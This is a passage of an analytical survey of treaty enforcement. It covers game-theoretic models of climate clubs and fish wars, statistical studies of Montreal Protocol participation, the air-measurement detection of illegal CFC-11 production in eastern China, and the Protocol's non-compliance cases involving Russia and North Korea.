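Sanctions may divide states into two groups instead of uniting them. Barrett and Dannenberg describe a 2015 model by the economist William Nordhaus, in which members of a "climate club" adopt a carbon tax and put tariffs on imports from non-members. Depending on the tax and the tariff, every country joins, none does, or only some do, in which case trade between members and non-members stays restricted.

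Nordhaus assumed that outsiders had agreed not to retaliate, which Barrett and Dannenberg consider unrealistic. In their model, where all countries are alike, partial clubs disappear once outsiders can retaliate, leaving only full membership or none. But this result depends on that similarity. Suppose the ten states belong to two groups of five that trade mostly among themselves. A broken link lowers each side's payoff by 1 within a group, but by only 0.1 across groups. If the first group has joined and the second has not, the outcome is as follows.

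- A member gets 5 × 2 − 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it left, it would get 8 − 4 = 4, so it stays.
- An outsider gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If it joined, it would get 12 − 5 − 4 = 3, so it stays out.

The split is therefore stable, although all ten states would be better off in a universal treaty. The ban holds the first group together, but it also deters each state in the second group from joining alone. More trade between the groups would help. If each broken link between the groups cost more than 0.2, members would start to leave. The states in the second group would still not join one at a time, so the two groups would have to negotiate for them to join together.

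In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) also studied two groups of countries, which differed in their demand for fuel and the harm they suffered from using it. They found that an embargo could hold together a global agreement that would otherwise fail, but was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive in other cases.

Karp and Sakamoto doubt that states always need sanctions. In their model, the parties can abandon an agreement and reopen talks. A member of a three-state agreement gets a payoff of 1, while the average across all ten states is 4.5, so it would rather reopen talks and hope to be an outsider next time. Members of a large agreement have less to gain from starting again, unless they expect another large one to follow soon. Patient states can therefore reach a lasting agreement after several short-lived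 ones, but whether they do depends on what they believe about their chances.

An older reply is that a patient state would not cheat if all the others would respond by ending their own abatement forever. Barrett objects that the others would be punishing themselves and could do better by renegotiating. He notes that once states can renegotiate, this threat may fail to sustain full cooperation among three or more of them.

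*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes a milder punishment, in which members sign only a short-term agreement if a country stays away, and wait for it to return. Short-term agreements discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has already invested can expect a tighter limit at the next negotiation. The absent country also loses from the lower investment, so staying away is less attractive and the agreement can support a larger coalition. Grabisch and colleagues find that charging states for leaving can also enlarge the coalition. In the ten-state game, a charge above 3 would keep any member from leaving but wouldn't give an outsider a reason to join.

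### What payments can do

Payments between members achieve little in the basic game. A coalition of four has 4 × 3 = 12 to divide, but each member could get 6 by leaving. Keeping all four would take 24, so no payments among them can work. Barrett concludes more generally that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation states can enforce, because somebody has to make the payers pay. In his view, the Montreal Protocol's payments replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with that of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

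Payments matter more when states differ. Suppose one of the ten states gets only 0.3 from each abatement. In a universal treaty it gets 3 − 5 = −2, so it would be better off with no treaty. But if the other nine have joined, staying out gives it 2.7 − 9 = −6.3, so the trade ban forces it to join. A payment of 2 would leave it no worse off than without a treaty. Barrett argues for combining trade threats with payments because the threat gets countries to join and the compensation makes it fair to threaten those that would otherwise lose.

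Payments between countries help in some models but not in others. Harstad's survey cites one model in which a large coalition of very different countries needs payments to form, and another in which payments increase emissions. A country that expects to be paid for each cut has less reason to commit to cuts without payment. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), a paper on climate treaties, compares penalties for outsiders with incentives for members. It reports that both sustain coalitions of similar size, but that penalties cut emissions more while incentives leave the countries better off overall.

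### The fish war

Fishing has to be modeled as a different game, because a rival can catch the fish that a state leaves in the water. The standard model is Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980), in which two countries fish the same stock year after year. Each bases its catch on the current size of the stock and ignores the other's past behavior.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose the unfished stock is 100,000 tonnes, and the fraction of it left after fishing grows to its square root by the next year, so 16 per cent becomes 40 per cent. Each state values a given percentage rise in its catch the same whatever the size of the catch, and counts next year's benefits at 80 per cent of this year's. The fishery settles at these levels.

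| | Stock before fishing | Catch per state | Left to breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state chooses alone | 25,000 | 9,375 | 6,250 |
| The two agree on catches | 40,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |

A state that leaves a tonne of fish in the water gives up the whole tonne, but its rival will catch part of what grows from it. Each state therefore takes 37.5 per cent of the stock when it chooses alone and 30 per cent under the agreement. Without the agreement, both end up with smaller catches because the stock has shrunk. *Fish Wars*, a later paper, extends the model to any number of states. More rivals make the outcome worse, and with three states in this example, the stock falls to about 18,000 tonnes and each catches about 5,000.

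A state that cheated on the agreement could take 16,800 tonnes in its best year of cheating, instead of 12,000. If the other state then went back to fishing for itself, the cheat's later losses would outweigh the extra fish, so with these numbers the agreement can enforce itself. A state that cared much less about the future would cheat. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied threats of this kind, which depend on past behaviour, and asked which would survive if the states could renegotiate.

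Side payments can make the agreement more valuable when one fleet is more efficient. Suppose the first state earns $400 a tonne and the second $200. If each catches 12,000 tonnes, they earn $4.8 million and $2.4 million. If the first catches all 24,000 tonnes, it earns $9.6 million, and it could pay the second $3 million and keep $6.6 million. Both would be better off, and they would no longer need to agree on whose boats should catch the fish. But the second state would depend on a yearly payment, and may find it hard to rebuild its fleet if the payments stop. ICCAT's ban on selling quota rules out the simplest form of this bargain.

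New entrants can leave states worse off for having restrained their catch. Suppose a distant fleet can fish profitably only when the stock exceeds 30,000 tonnes. It stays away while the two states overfish, and arrives after they have let the stock recover to 40,000. If they have to give it an equal share, each of the three gets 8,000 tonnes, less than the 9,375 each of the two states caught before they cooperated. If they foresee this, they have no reason to rebuild the stock. They could avoid the problem by making the newcomer buy its share from them, but only if they can keep it out until it pays.

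### What real negotiations lack

Most of these games assume that states are alike, so only the number of members matters. In the ozone talks, no number of small countries could have made up for losing the United States or the European Community. The games also assume that everyone knows the costs and benefits. Governments have to estimate them, and they have a reason to exaggerate their costs when a higher figure would bring a larger share or more compensation.

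The basic game leaves out hidden cheating, which would let a state keep both its trade and its savings. Harstad's model, like most, treats each country as a single decision-maker acting for its people, with no elections and no industry lobbying for an exemption. Outside the model, a change of government can end a commitment that is still in the country's interest.

Actual treaties often have many more members than the models predict. Karp and Sakamoto cite a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements and related instruments between 1800 and 2018, some with many members. Either the large treaties required little of their members, or the models omit some of the reasons states cooperate. Harstad counts only two global climate treaties, Kyoto and Paris, which are too few to show which explanation is right.

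The basic game also leaves out the division of the limit, because it gives each state the same task. Real negotiators have to agree on baselines and shares before any state can tell whether it would gain by joining.

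## Statistical and cost studies of why states joined and cut

Almost every state joined the Montreal Protocol, and CFC use fell to nearly nothing. The treaty's provisions may have caused this, or most states may have wanted to cut anyway because substitutes were arriving and the threat to health looked enormous. In a 1994 paper, Barrett leaned towards the second explanation and suggested that the treaty may not have achieved much more than states would have achieved separately. Which explanation is right matters to anyone hoping to copy the treaty, because negotiators can adopt its trade ban but can't count on a cheap substitute becoming available.

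### What the United States expected to gain

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States backed the Montreal Protocol because it expected to gain far more than it would spend. He cites EPA estimates from the time. The monetary figures cover only the United States and are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
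| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have recovered its costs 65 times over even if no other state had cut. It resembles a state in the ten-state game whose own benefit from abating exceeds its cost. Such a state abates whatever the others do, even without a trade ban. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, which helped EPA win an argument with budget officials who opposed strict controls.

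The Montreal Protocol appears well worth its cost on either of two sets of estimates, though the size of the benefit depends heavily on effects far in the future. EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and it gave future deaths nearly as much weight as present ones. Worldwide estimates based on a 1997 Canadian study stop at 2060 and include only 333,500 avoided deaths. In those estimates, the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials alone came to $459 billion, about twice the estimated cost of $235 billion.

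The last row of the table shows why the United States still wanted a treaty. Cutting alone would have delayed the damage, but growing use in other countries would have offset nearly all of the benefit by 2100. The estimates are good evidence that the United States would have cut without a treaty, but not that other countries would have. European governments had proposed only a freeze. Sunstein notes that many developing countries also had less to gain, because skin cancer from ultraviolet light mainly threatens people with light skin.

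### Substitutes and the companies that made them

Companies in eight countries made most of the world's CFCs, according to *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003). A few companies could therefore make the treaty much easier or much harder to agree. CFCs were also a fairly small business for their makers. The OECD reports that American companies sold a little over $500 million worth a year, although the goods and services that relied on CFCs were worth $28 billion.

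DuPont, the largest producer, told the US Senate in the 1970s that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was speculative. In October 1986, according to the OECD, it announced that with "appropriate incentives" it could bring large quantities of substitutes to market within five years. Shortly before that, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users had endorsed international controls. In March 1988, over a year before the first limits took effect, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Longden (2014), in *Going Forward by Looking Backwards on the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, lists a supportive industry and affordable substitutes among the main reasons the ozone talks succeeded where the climate talks stalled.

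But the substitutes generally cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were freely available. DuPont seems to have acknowledged this in its condition about incentives. The company also warned that an agreement had to cover as many countries as possible, or production would move to those that stayed out. Its support therefore depended partly on wide membership and on preventing relocation, both of which the trade measures were meant to achieve. This makes it difficult to treat industry's change of mind as separate from the treaty.

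Most companies did not expect the change to be cheap either. According to a review of American case studies quoted by the OECD, industries uniformly denied having any acceptable, economically viable alternative to CFCs. Many later eliminated CFCs sooner or at lower cost than predicted. Low costs that became clear only afterwards can help explain why governments kept to the limits and tightened them, but not why they accepted the limits in 1987, except where officials already had more optimistic estimates, as those at the EPA did.

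### Whether countries cut before they had to

If the treaty only recorded cuts that states already wanted to make, they should have started cutting before it bound them. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this using changes in CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989. They reasoned that if governments acted purely for their own countries, richer countries would want more ozone protection, and their cuts should rise roughly in a straight line with national income. The data fitted this pattern once they allowed for differences in how much countries valued protection. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with each state doing what was best for itself, given what the others did.

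Other features of the data supported the same conclusion. Countries that had not yet ratified cut their emissions by 41 per cent on average, and developing countries cut by more than 45 per cent, though the treaty did not yet require it.

However, Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that the World Resources Institute, which compiled the data, had estimated many of the figures. The estimates showed larger cuts than governments reported to UNEP, and the institute's estimation method seems to have created a link between cuts and income. When Wagner repeated the test with UNEP's figures, he rejected the straight-line relationship.

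Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments could respond only to the information available at the time, which was the institute's. This seems weak, because the test has to explain what countries actually cut, and the institute's datasets date from 1990 and 1992, after the cuts. They argued more convincingly that large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching their factories to substitutes, which could distort the UNEP figures. Still, the original result now looks too fragile to rely on heavily.

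Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, argue instead that the treaty caused the early cuts, because developing countries wanted to get below 0.3 kilograms per person and qualify as Article 5 parties. This could be true of a few countries near the threshold, but not of the largest developing countries. China used about 0.04 kilograms per person in 1986, and India used far less.

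The prospect of a treaty may also have raised output beforehand. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating. Auffhammer and colleagues treated the United States as one player and the other main producers as a second, each choosing its output in response to the other's, and allowed for economic growth and the price of oil. They found that the responses changed once negotiations began, and that this on balance raised world production. Producers may have been trying to raise their countries' baselines. If so, part of the fall after 1986 only reversed an increase that the expected treaty had caused. The evidence is thin, because there are only five years of data from the negotiating period.

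### What would have happened without a treaty

Early cuts reveal little about the long run, when developing countries would have become the main users. Swanson and Mason tried to project CFC production without a treaty. They used data on 29 countries from 1976 to 1988, when governments knew about the danger but no international limits applied. Leaving out the other terms, their estimate of production per person was

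3.56 × income − 0.111 × income²,

with income per person in thousands of 1986 dollars. Production rises with income at first and then falls, a pattern that economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. It peaks at 3.56 ÷ (2 × 0.111), or about $16,000. The average income in the sample was $7,400, so most countries would have gone on increasing their production for decades. Swanson and Mason project that the world total would have tripled in fifty years. Mason and Swanson (2003), in *A Kuznets curve analysis of ozone-depleting substances*, the published version, attribute the increase to the poorest countries.

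The projection is probably too high. The two income terms are not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the authors had to construct much of the national data. More importantly, most of the period came before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and before substitutes were close to market. Extending its trends for fifty years assumes that neither development would have changed anyone's behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

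Even if the projection is inaccurate, the view that states would have cut anyway fits the large developing countries badly, though it fits the United States well. China and India refused to join without financial help, which suggests that they did not already find cutting worthwhile.

### Who ratified, and when

Ratification dates are public and exact, so researchers have used them to study why states joined. If states were free riding, each new ratification should have made the remaining states less inclined to follow. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) modelled the decision to ratify the Protocol and rejected free riding as a motive for staying out. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, who surveyed such studies in *The Participation Dilemma* (2022), also interpret the result as evidence that the incentive to free ride was weak. The result doesn't show why it was weak. The treaty may have been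 worth joining for its own sake, or the trade bans in Article 4 may have made staying out too costly.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, estimated how much one state's ratification hastened another's. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the benefit of membership grows over time. He fitted the model to the actual ratification dates. According to Bellelli and colleagues, ratifications encouraged one another, which shortened the average wait by 12 per cent, or 208 days. Trade relationships had the strongest influence, accounting for an 11 per cent reduction.

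This fits the trade-ban model, in which joining becomes more attractive as more partners join. But the effect is much smaller than the model's tipping point would suggest, because it is a delay of a few months rather than a decision to stay out for good. The estimate also can't isolate the effect of Article 4. A government may follow its trading partners because it fears a ban, because its companies already have to meet the partners' standards, or both. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) develops a similar model for global environmental treaties generally, in which countries can also leave.

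Comparing treaties gives more direct evidence about the trade ban. Neumayer's 2002 study, as described by Bellelli and colleagues, covered six treaties and 175 countries. It found that a country's level of trade was related to ratification of the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but not significantly related to ratification of the other three, including Kyoto. This is what one would expect if trade bans worked, although six treaties are very few and they differ in many other ways.

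Studies with larger samples provide more evidence about the other devices. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Koubi (2013) compared 200 environmental agreements and found that stricter obligations deterred states from joining, while stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. Other studies in the survey found that states were more likely to ratify treaties that offered financial or technical help, and treaties that required a minimum number of members before taking effect. Negotiators choose these features with particular states in mind, so the studies cannot establish that adding a fund to another treaty would attract the same number of members.

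### Trade agreements and the ozone amendments

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, studied the four amendments to the Montreal Protocol adopted between 1990 and 1999. They left out the original treaty because most countries had joined it before any regional trade agreement contained clauses on ozone. They estimated how a country's chance of ratifying an amendment in a given year changed with the number of trade agreements it belonged to and the number of ozone clauses in them.

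| Amendment | Increase per trade agreement | Further increase per ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal (1997) | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing (1999) | 8–48% | 16–77% |

Each range covers estimates from two statistical methods. The ranges are wide, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. One method accounts for permanent differences between countries, but neither fully accounts for a government that becomes more outward-looking and then signs both trade agreements and environmental treaties.

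Lundberg and colleagues also compared countries' use of the chemicals with their limits for three years before and after they signed a trade agreement. After an agreement with no ozone clause, CFC use rose by about 980 weighted tonnes relative to the limit, but countries on average remained below it. After an agreement with such a clause, CFC use fell further below the limit. Letting partners enforce the clause through the agreement's dispute procedure made no clear difference for CFCs or halons.

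Many countries were far below their limits, so the limits can't have been what held their use down in those years. This gives some support to the view that cheap substitutes caused much of the reduction. But payments from the Multilateral Fund could also have brought developing countries' use down early. The countries also reported these figures themselves.

None of these studies can measure the effect of Article 4, because every state that hesitated faced the same article. The Montreal Protocol also has no lasting group of non-members to compare with its members. *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?* (Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines, 2003) makes such a comparison for the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides, using data from 1980 to 1996 on 25 European countries, some of which never ratified it. It estimates that emissions in the countries that ratified fell about 2.4 per cent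 a year faster than they would have without the treaty. This estimate assumes that emissions in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

The Kigali Amendment offers a partial substitute. About nine in ten parties accepted it within ten years, although its ban on trade with non-parties has not yet started. Most states evidently did not need a ban already in force, but they may have joined because they expected one or wanted money for the transition.

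### Scoring the fisheries bodies

There are enough regional fisheries bodies for researchers to compare them. In *Failing the high seas*, Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly (2010) scored eighteen of them on how well their rules and procedures matched a list of good practices, and on the condition of the stocks they managed. The average scores were 57 per cent and 49 per cent respectively. About two thirds of the high-seas stocks under their management were depleted or overexploited.

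The second score is a poor measure of what a body has achieved. A commission that took over a collapsed stock and stopped the decline could score worse than one that did nothing about a stock few fishers wanted. *Effects of biological, economic and management factors on tuna and billfish stock status* (Pons and colleagues, 2017) compared stocks, accounting for their biology, value and fishing history. Valuable, long-lived species that had been fished hard for a long time were in the worst condition. Of the management measures, enforced total allowable catches did the most to rebuild overfished stocks. This supports setting a total, but it does not separate the effect of the total from the effect of dividing it into national shares.

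More recent work on tuna is more encouraging. In *Seventy years of tunas, billfishes, and sharks as sentinels of global ocean health*, Juan-Jordá and colleagues (2022) estimated extinction risk for each year since 1950. For tunas and billfishes, the risk rose for about 58 years and then began to fall, which they attribute to better management. It was still rising for sharks, which often die on the same hooks and in the same nets but have had far less protection. Sharks are a rough comparison group, since many breed too slowly to recover as fast as tuna would under the same limits.

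## What air measurements and compliance cases show about the ozone limits

Most studies of why states cut their CFC use rely on governments' own reports. Scientists can also check the results independently, because the controlled chemicals escape into the air and stay there for decades. Air measurements have confirmed most of the treaty's results and exposed a large violation that no government had declared.

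### The chemicals and the ozone layer today

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Levels in the air fall much more slowly than production, because CFC-11 lasts about 50 years on average and CFC-12 about 100, and old foam and refrigerators keep leaking both. CFC-11 peaked at nearly 270 parts per trillion in the early 1990s and was still at about 224 in 2020. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the level of these chemicals in the stratosphere over Antarctica, measured by their combined effect, has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

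WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. In the 2022 edition, they projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stayed in place. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

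The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) reports that its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. One of the scientists involved estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

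### What governments report and what the air reveals

Article 7 of the Protocol requires each party to report its annual production, imports and exports within nine months of the year's end. Governments collect these figures from companies, so the reports omit any production or trade that a company hides from its government or a government hides from the other parties. The secretariat can check the reports for gaps and inconsistencies, but it cannot inspect factories.

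Air measurements allow scientists to estimate emissions without relying on government reports. CFC-11 breaks down almost entirely in the stratosphere, which removes roughly 2 per cent of the atmospheric total each year. Suppose, in round figures, that the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes and therefore loses 110,000 tonnes a year. If measurements show the total falling by only 50,000 tonnes a year, emissions must be 60,000 tonnes a year. If the fall slows to 35,000 tonnes, emissions have risen to 75,000 tonnes.

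Some emissions are lawful, since the Protocol limits production and consumption rather than leaks from old equipment. Scientists therefore have to estimate how much existing foam and refrigerators should be releasing before they can call any emissions unexpected. They also have to know how fast the atmosphere removes the gas. If it removed 1.8 per cent a year instead of 2, the first estimate in the example would drop from 60,000 tonnes to 49,000. Scientists can detect a change in emissions more easily than they can measure the level, because an error in the removal rate affects the earlier and later estimates alike, unless the rate itself has changed.

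### The CFC-11 case

The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in Nature that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The team's more detailed simulations suggested that changes in the stratosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase.

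Two other signs pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which would happen if more gas was entering the air in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants, which suggested a source in eastern Asia. The team concluded that faster demolition of old buildings, which releases CFC-11 from insulation, could not explain the increase, so someone was probably making the chemical again.

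The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese companies that made insulating foam. In July 2018 it reported that 18 of them, in ten provinces, had confirmed using CFC-11. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* says the group has prioritized strengthening the Protocol's institutions since it exposed the illegal production.

In May 2019 a second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University, traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The team used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where instruments recorded short spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from a factory region. It then used weather models to work out where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give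 or take 3,000, with most of the increase around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The team could not locate the source of the rest because few other industrial regions have suitable stations nearby.

The Chinese government doubted that illegal production was so large. It told the other parties in late 2018 that it had inspected more than a thousand companies and found CFC-11 at only a few. But it also tightened supervision of plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and began to expand its own air monitoring. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of a foam company for using CFC-11.

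Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a single year, and by 2019 they were back to roughly their 2008 to 2012 level. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the decline, though that share has a wide margin of error.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Emissions begin to rise | about 2012–2013 |
| Scientists publish the global increase | May 2018 |
| Scientists trace much of it to eastern China | May 2019 |
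| Emissions return to their earlier level | 2019 |
| Scientists publish the decline | February 2021 |

Illegal producers therefore had about five years before anyone publicly reported the problem. Part of this delay is hard to avoid because scientists need several years of data to tell a real change from a fluctuation in the weather. The response was much faster than the detection. The timing suggests that exposure and the Chinese crackdown ended most of the production, though measurements alone cannot prove why the factories stopped.

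The harm to the ozone layer was probably small because the episode was short. Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, simulated what would happen if it continued. Ten years of production for foam would have delayed the end of the ozone hole by a few years, and continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed it by well over a decade. However, foam holds most of its CFC-11 for a long time. Montzka's team estimated in 2021 that unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock that has yet to escape. That wide range shows how much harder it is to estimate production than emissions from air measurements.

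### Emissions that remain unexplained or exempt

The same comparison has revealed another discrepancy, which the parties have been much slower to resolve. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and the Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy it as far as practicable. Emissions estimated from air measurements exceed those that can be accounted for on the ground by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), an account of that year's meeting of the parties. The treaty gives HFC-23 a warming potential of 14,800, so the gap is equivalent to 142 to 197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

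The Protocol's expert panels found no new industry that could explain the gap. They noted that a market in credits for destroying HFC-23 ended in 2015, when the figures began to diverge widely, but called any link speculative. If companies had been destroying the gas mainly because they were paid to, they may have started venting it when the payments stopped. Some delegates in 2025 questioned the point of asking for another update. In November 2026 the parties still requested more analysis and encouraged governments to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on air measurements.

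Any substantial new production of CFC-11 was almost certainly illegal, and measurements from nearby stations indicated which region the emissions came from. But plants may lawfully produce HFC-23 as a by-product, so the dispute is about how much of it they destroy. Measuring excess HFC-23 in the air doesn't show which plant failed to destroy it.

Chemicals also escape from feedstock use, which the Protocol exempts from its limits. Negotiators accepted the exemption because they thought only about 0.5 per cent of feedstock leaked and expected production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study which found that feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Feedstock emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5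 per cent leaked.

The study estimates that leaks at current rates would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. That date can't be compared directly with the 2022 assessment's date of 2040 for most of the world. The study probably dates recovery by when ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine return to 1980 levels, which takes longer than for ozone itself to return.

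This can happen without any party cheating. The parties could tighten the exemption, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that a group negotiating on feedstock that year could not agree.

### Gaps in the monitoring network

Scientists could trace CFC-11 to eastern China because the monitoring stations at Gosan and Hateruma happened to be downwind. A similar factory in a region without such stations might still affect the global average, but nobody could easily tell which country it was in. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed new stations in under-represented regions, particularly in the global South, including who would pay for them, who could use the data and who would be liable. They disagreed about matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision.

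WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes how its Global Atmosphere Watch programme coordinates long-term measurements, while proposals to a small trust fund for additional work are considered as money allows. In 2025 the parties let the secretariat spend up to $100,000 from its reserves on monitoring in 2026. The existing network is shrinking. WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track long-term ozone recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

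Even a complete monitoring network could not replace inspectors. The 2018 estimate had a margin of error of 5,000 tonnes a year, more than many countries ever consumed, so a small country could exceed its limit many times over without visibly changing the global figure. Air measurements also cannot pinpoint a factory, and officials still have to go there to seize its stock. In the CFC-11 case, private investigators found users of the chemical, and Chinese officials had to enter the plants. The method works best for a large violation involving a long-lived gas with no natural source. Few other activities that governments might want to limit, including AI training, leave such a trace.

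### What happens to a party that exceeds its limits

The parties set up a non-compliance procedure provisionally in 1990 and made it permanent in 1992. A case can begin in three ways. Another party may complain, the secretariat may refer a problem it finds in the annual reports, or a government may admit that it cannot meet a limit despite its best efforts. The Implementation Committee examines the case and recommends a response, and the full meeting of the parties decides. A list adopted in 1992 gives the possible responses:

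- assistance, including help with collecting data, technology, training and money
- a formal caution
- suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, such as those concerning trade, production or funding

The committee usually begins by asking the government to explain the excess and propose a plan with yearly targets. If the government meets the targets, the parties continue to treat it as a member in good standing, so it remains eligible for aid. In their decision, the parties normally caution that they may act to stop other countries from supplying the chemical if the plan fails.

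This approach gives governments a reason to admit problems early, because doing so usually brings help rather than punishment. It seems sensible for a country that lacks money or trained officials. It does less to deter a government that could comply but prefers not to, since that government can expect at least one round of talks before it loses anything.

In November 2025 the parties suspended a country's trade privileges for the first time, ending all permitted trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other parties, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts. UN sanctions had already made it difficult to deliver the equipment that North Korea would normally have received as assistance. The case shows that the parties will use their most severe response, but they took more than thirty years to do so, and they used it against a country with few allies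 and little trade to lose. They never formally found China in breach over CFC-11, and their 2018 decision asked for information without naming any country.

The procedure also depends on the parties agreeing about who runs it. At the same 2025 meeting, they could not agree on who would represent the eastern European states on the Implementation Committee. They had to hold an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, where they confirmed the committee's members without a vote, which would have been the first in the Protocol's history.

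### Russia's missed deadline

Russia was the first major test of the non-compliance procedure. In May 1995, on behalf of itself and several neighbours, it told the other parties that it would be unable to stop producing and consuming CFCs by the January 1996 deadline, and asked for several more years. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and the factories had no money to convert. The Implementation Committee treated Russia's statement as an admission under the procedure, although Russia had not presented it as one.

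In December 1995 the parties supported international funding for Russia's phase-out, but made payment depend on Russia resolving the committee's questions about its data and plans. They also limited its exports. Russia could sell the controlled chemicals to former Soviet states that did not count as developing countries, such as Belarus and Ukraine, but those states were not to resell them. The other parties adopted the decision over Russia's strong objection to the trade limits.

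The trade limits and the funding supported each other. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, but the trade limits leave it with lawful buyers for only 6,000. Production becomes less profitable, and closing the factory for compensation becomes more attractive. The limits also keep cheap imports from undermining other countries' cuts. The funding gave Russia a reason to supply the figures that the committee needed to judge Russia's progress.

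Russia provided more data and a phase-out plan, and the Global Environment Facility began to release money. Donor countries later paid to close seven Russian factories that made CFCs and halons, and production stopped at the end of 2000, almost five years after the deadline. Russia had asked for roughly that much extra time.

It is hard to tell how much of this the trade limits achieved. Demand for CFCs had already fallen with the Russian economy, and the government badly needed foreign money. Smugglers also evaded the limits, selling Russian CFCs in western Europe and the United States in the 1990s. Above all, Russia had announced that it would miss the deadline, so the parties could bargain over a known excess with a government that wanted something from them, which is much easier than finding a hidden one.

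### Smuggling and the limits of licences

The parties added licensing rules in 1997 in response to such smuggling. A licence creates a record on each side of the border. For example, one country may record 100 tonnes of a refrigerant leaving for another country, which records only 60 tonnes arriving. The missing 40 tonnes may have entered illegally, gone elsewhere or arrived after the end of the year, but officials know which shipments to ask about. Under a voluntary scheme run by UNEP, the exporting country's officials can also check with the importing country before they let a shipment leave.

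The comparison fails if a smuggler gives both countries the same false description or avoids customs. It also cannot detect chemicals that never cross a border, so licences could not have exposed Chinese foam makers who were buying CFC-11 from Chinese factories.

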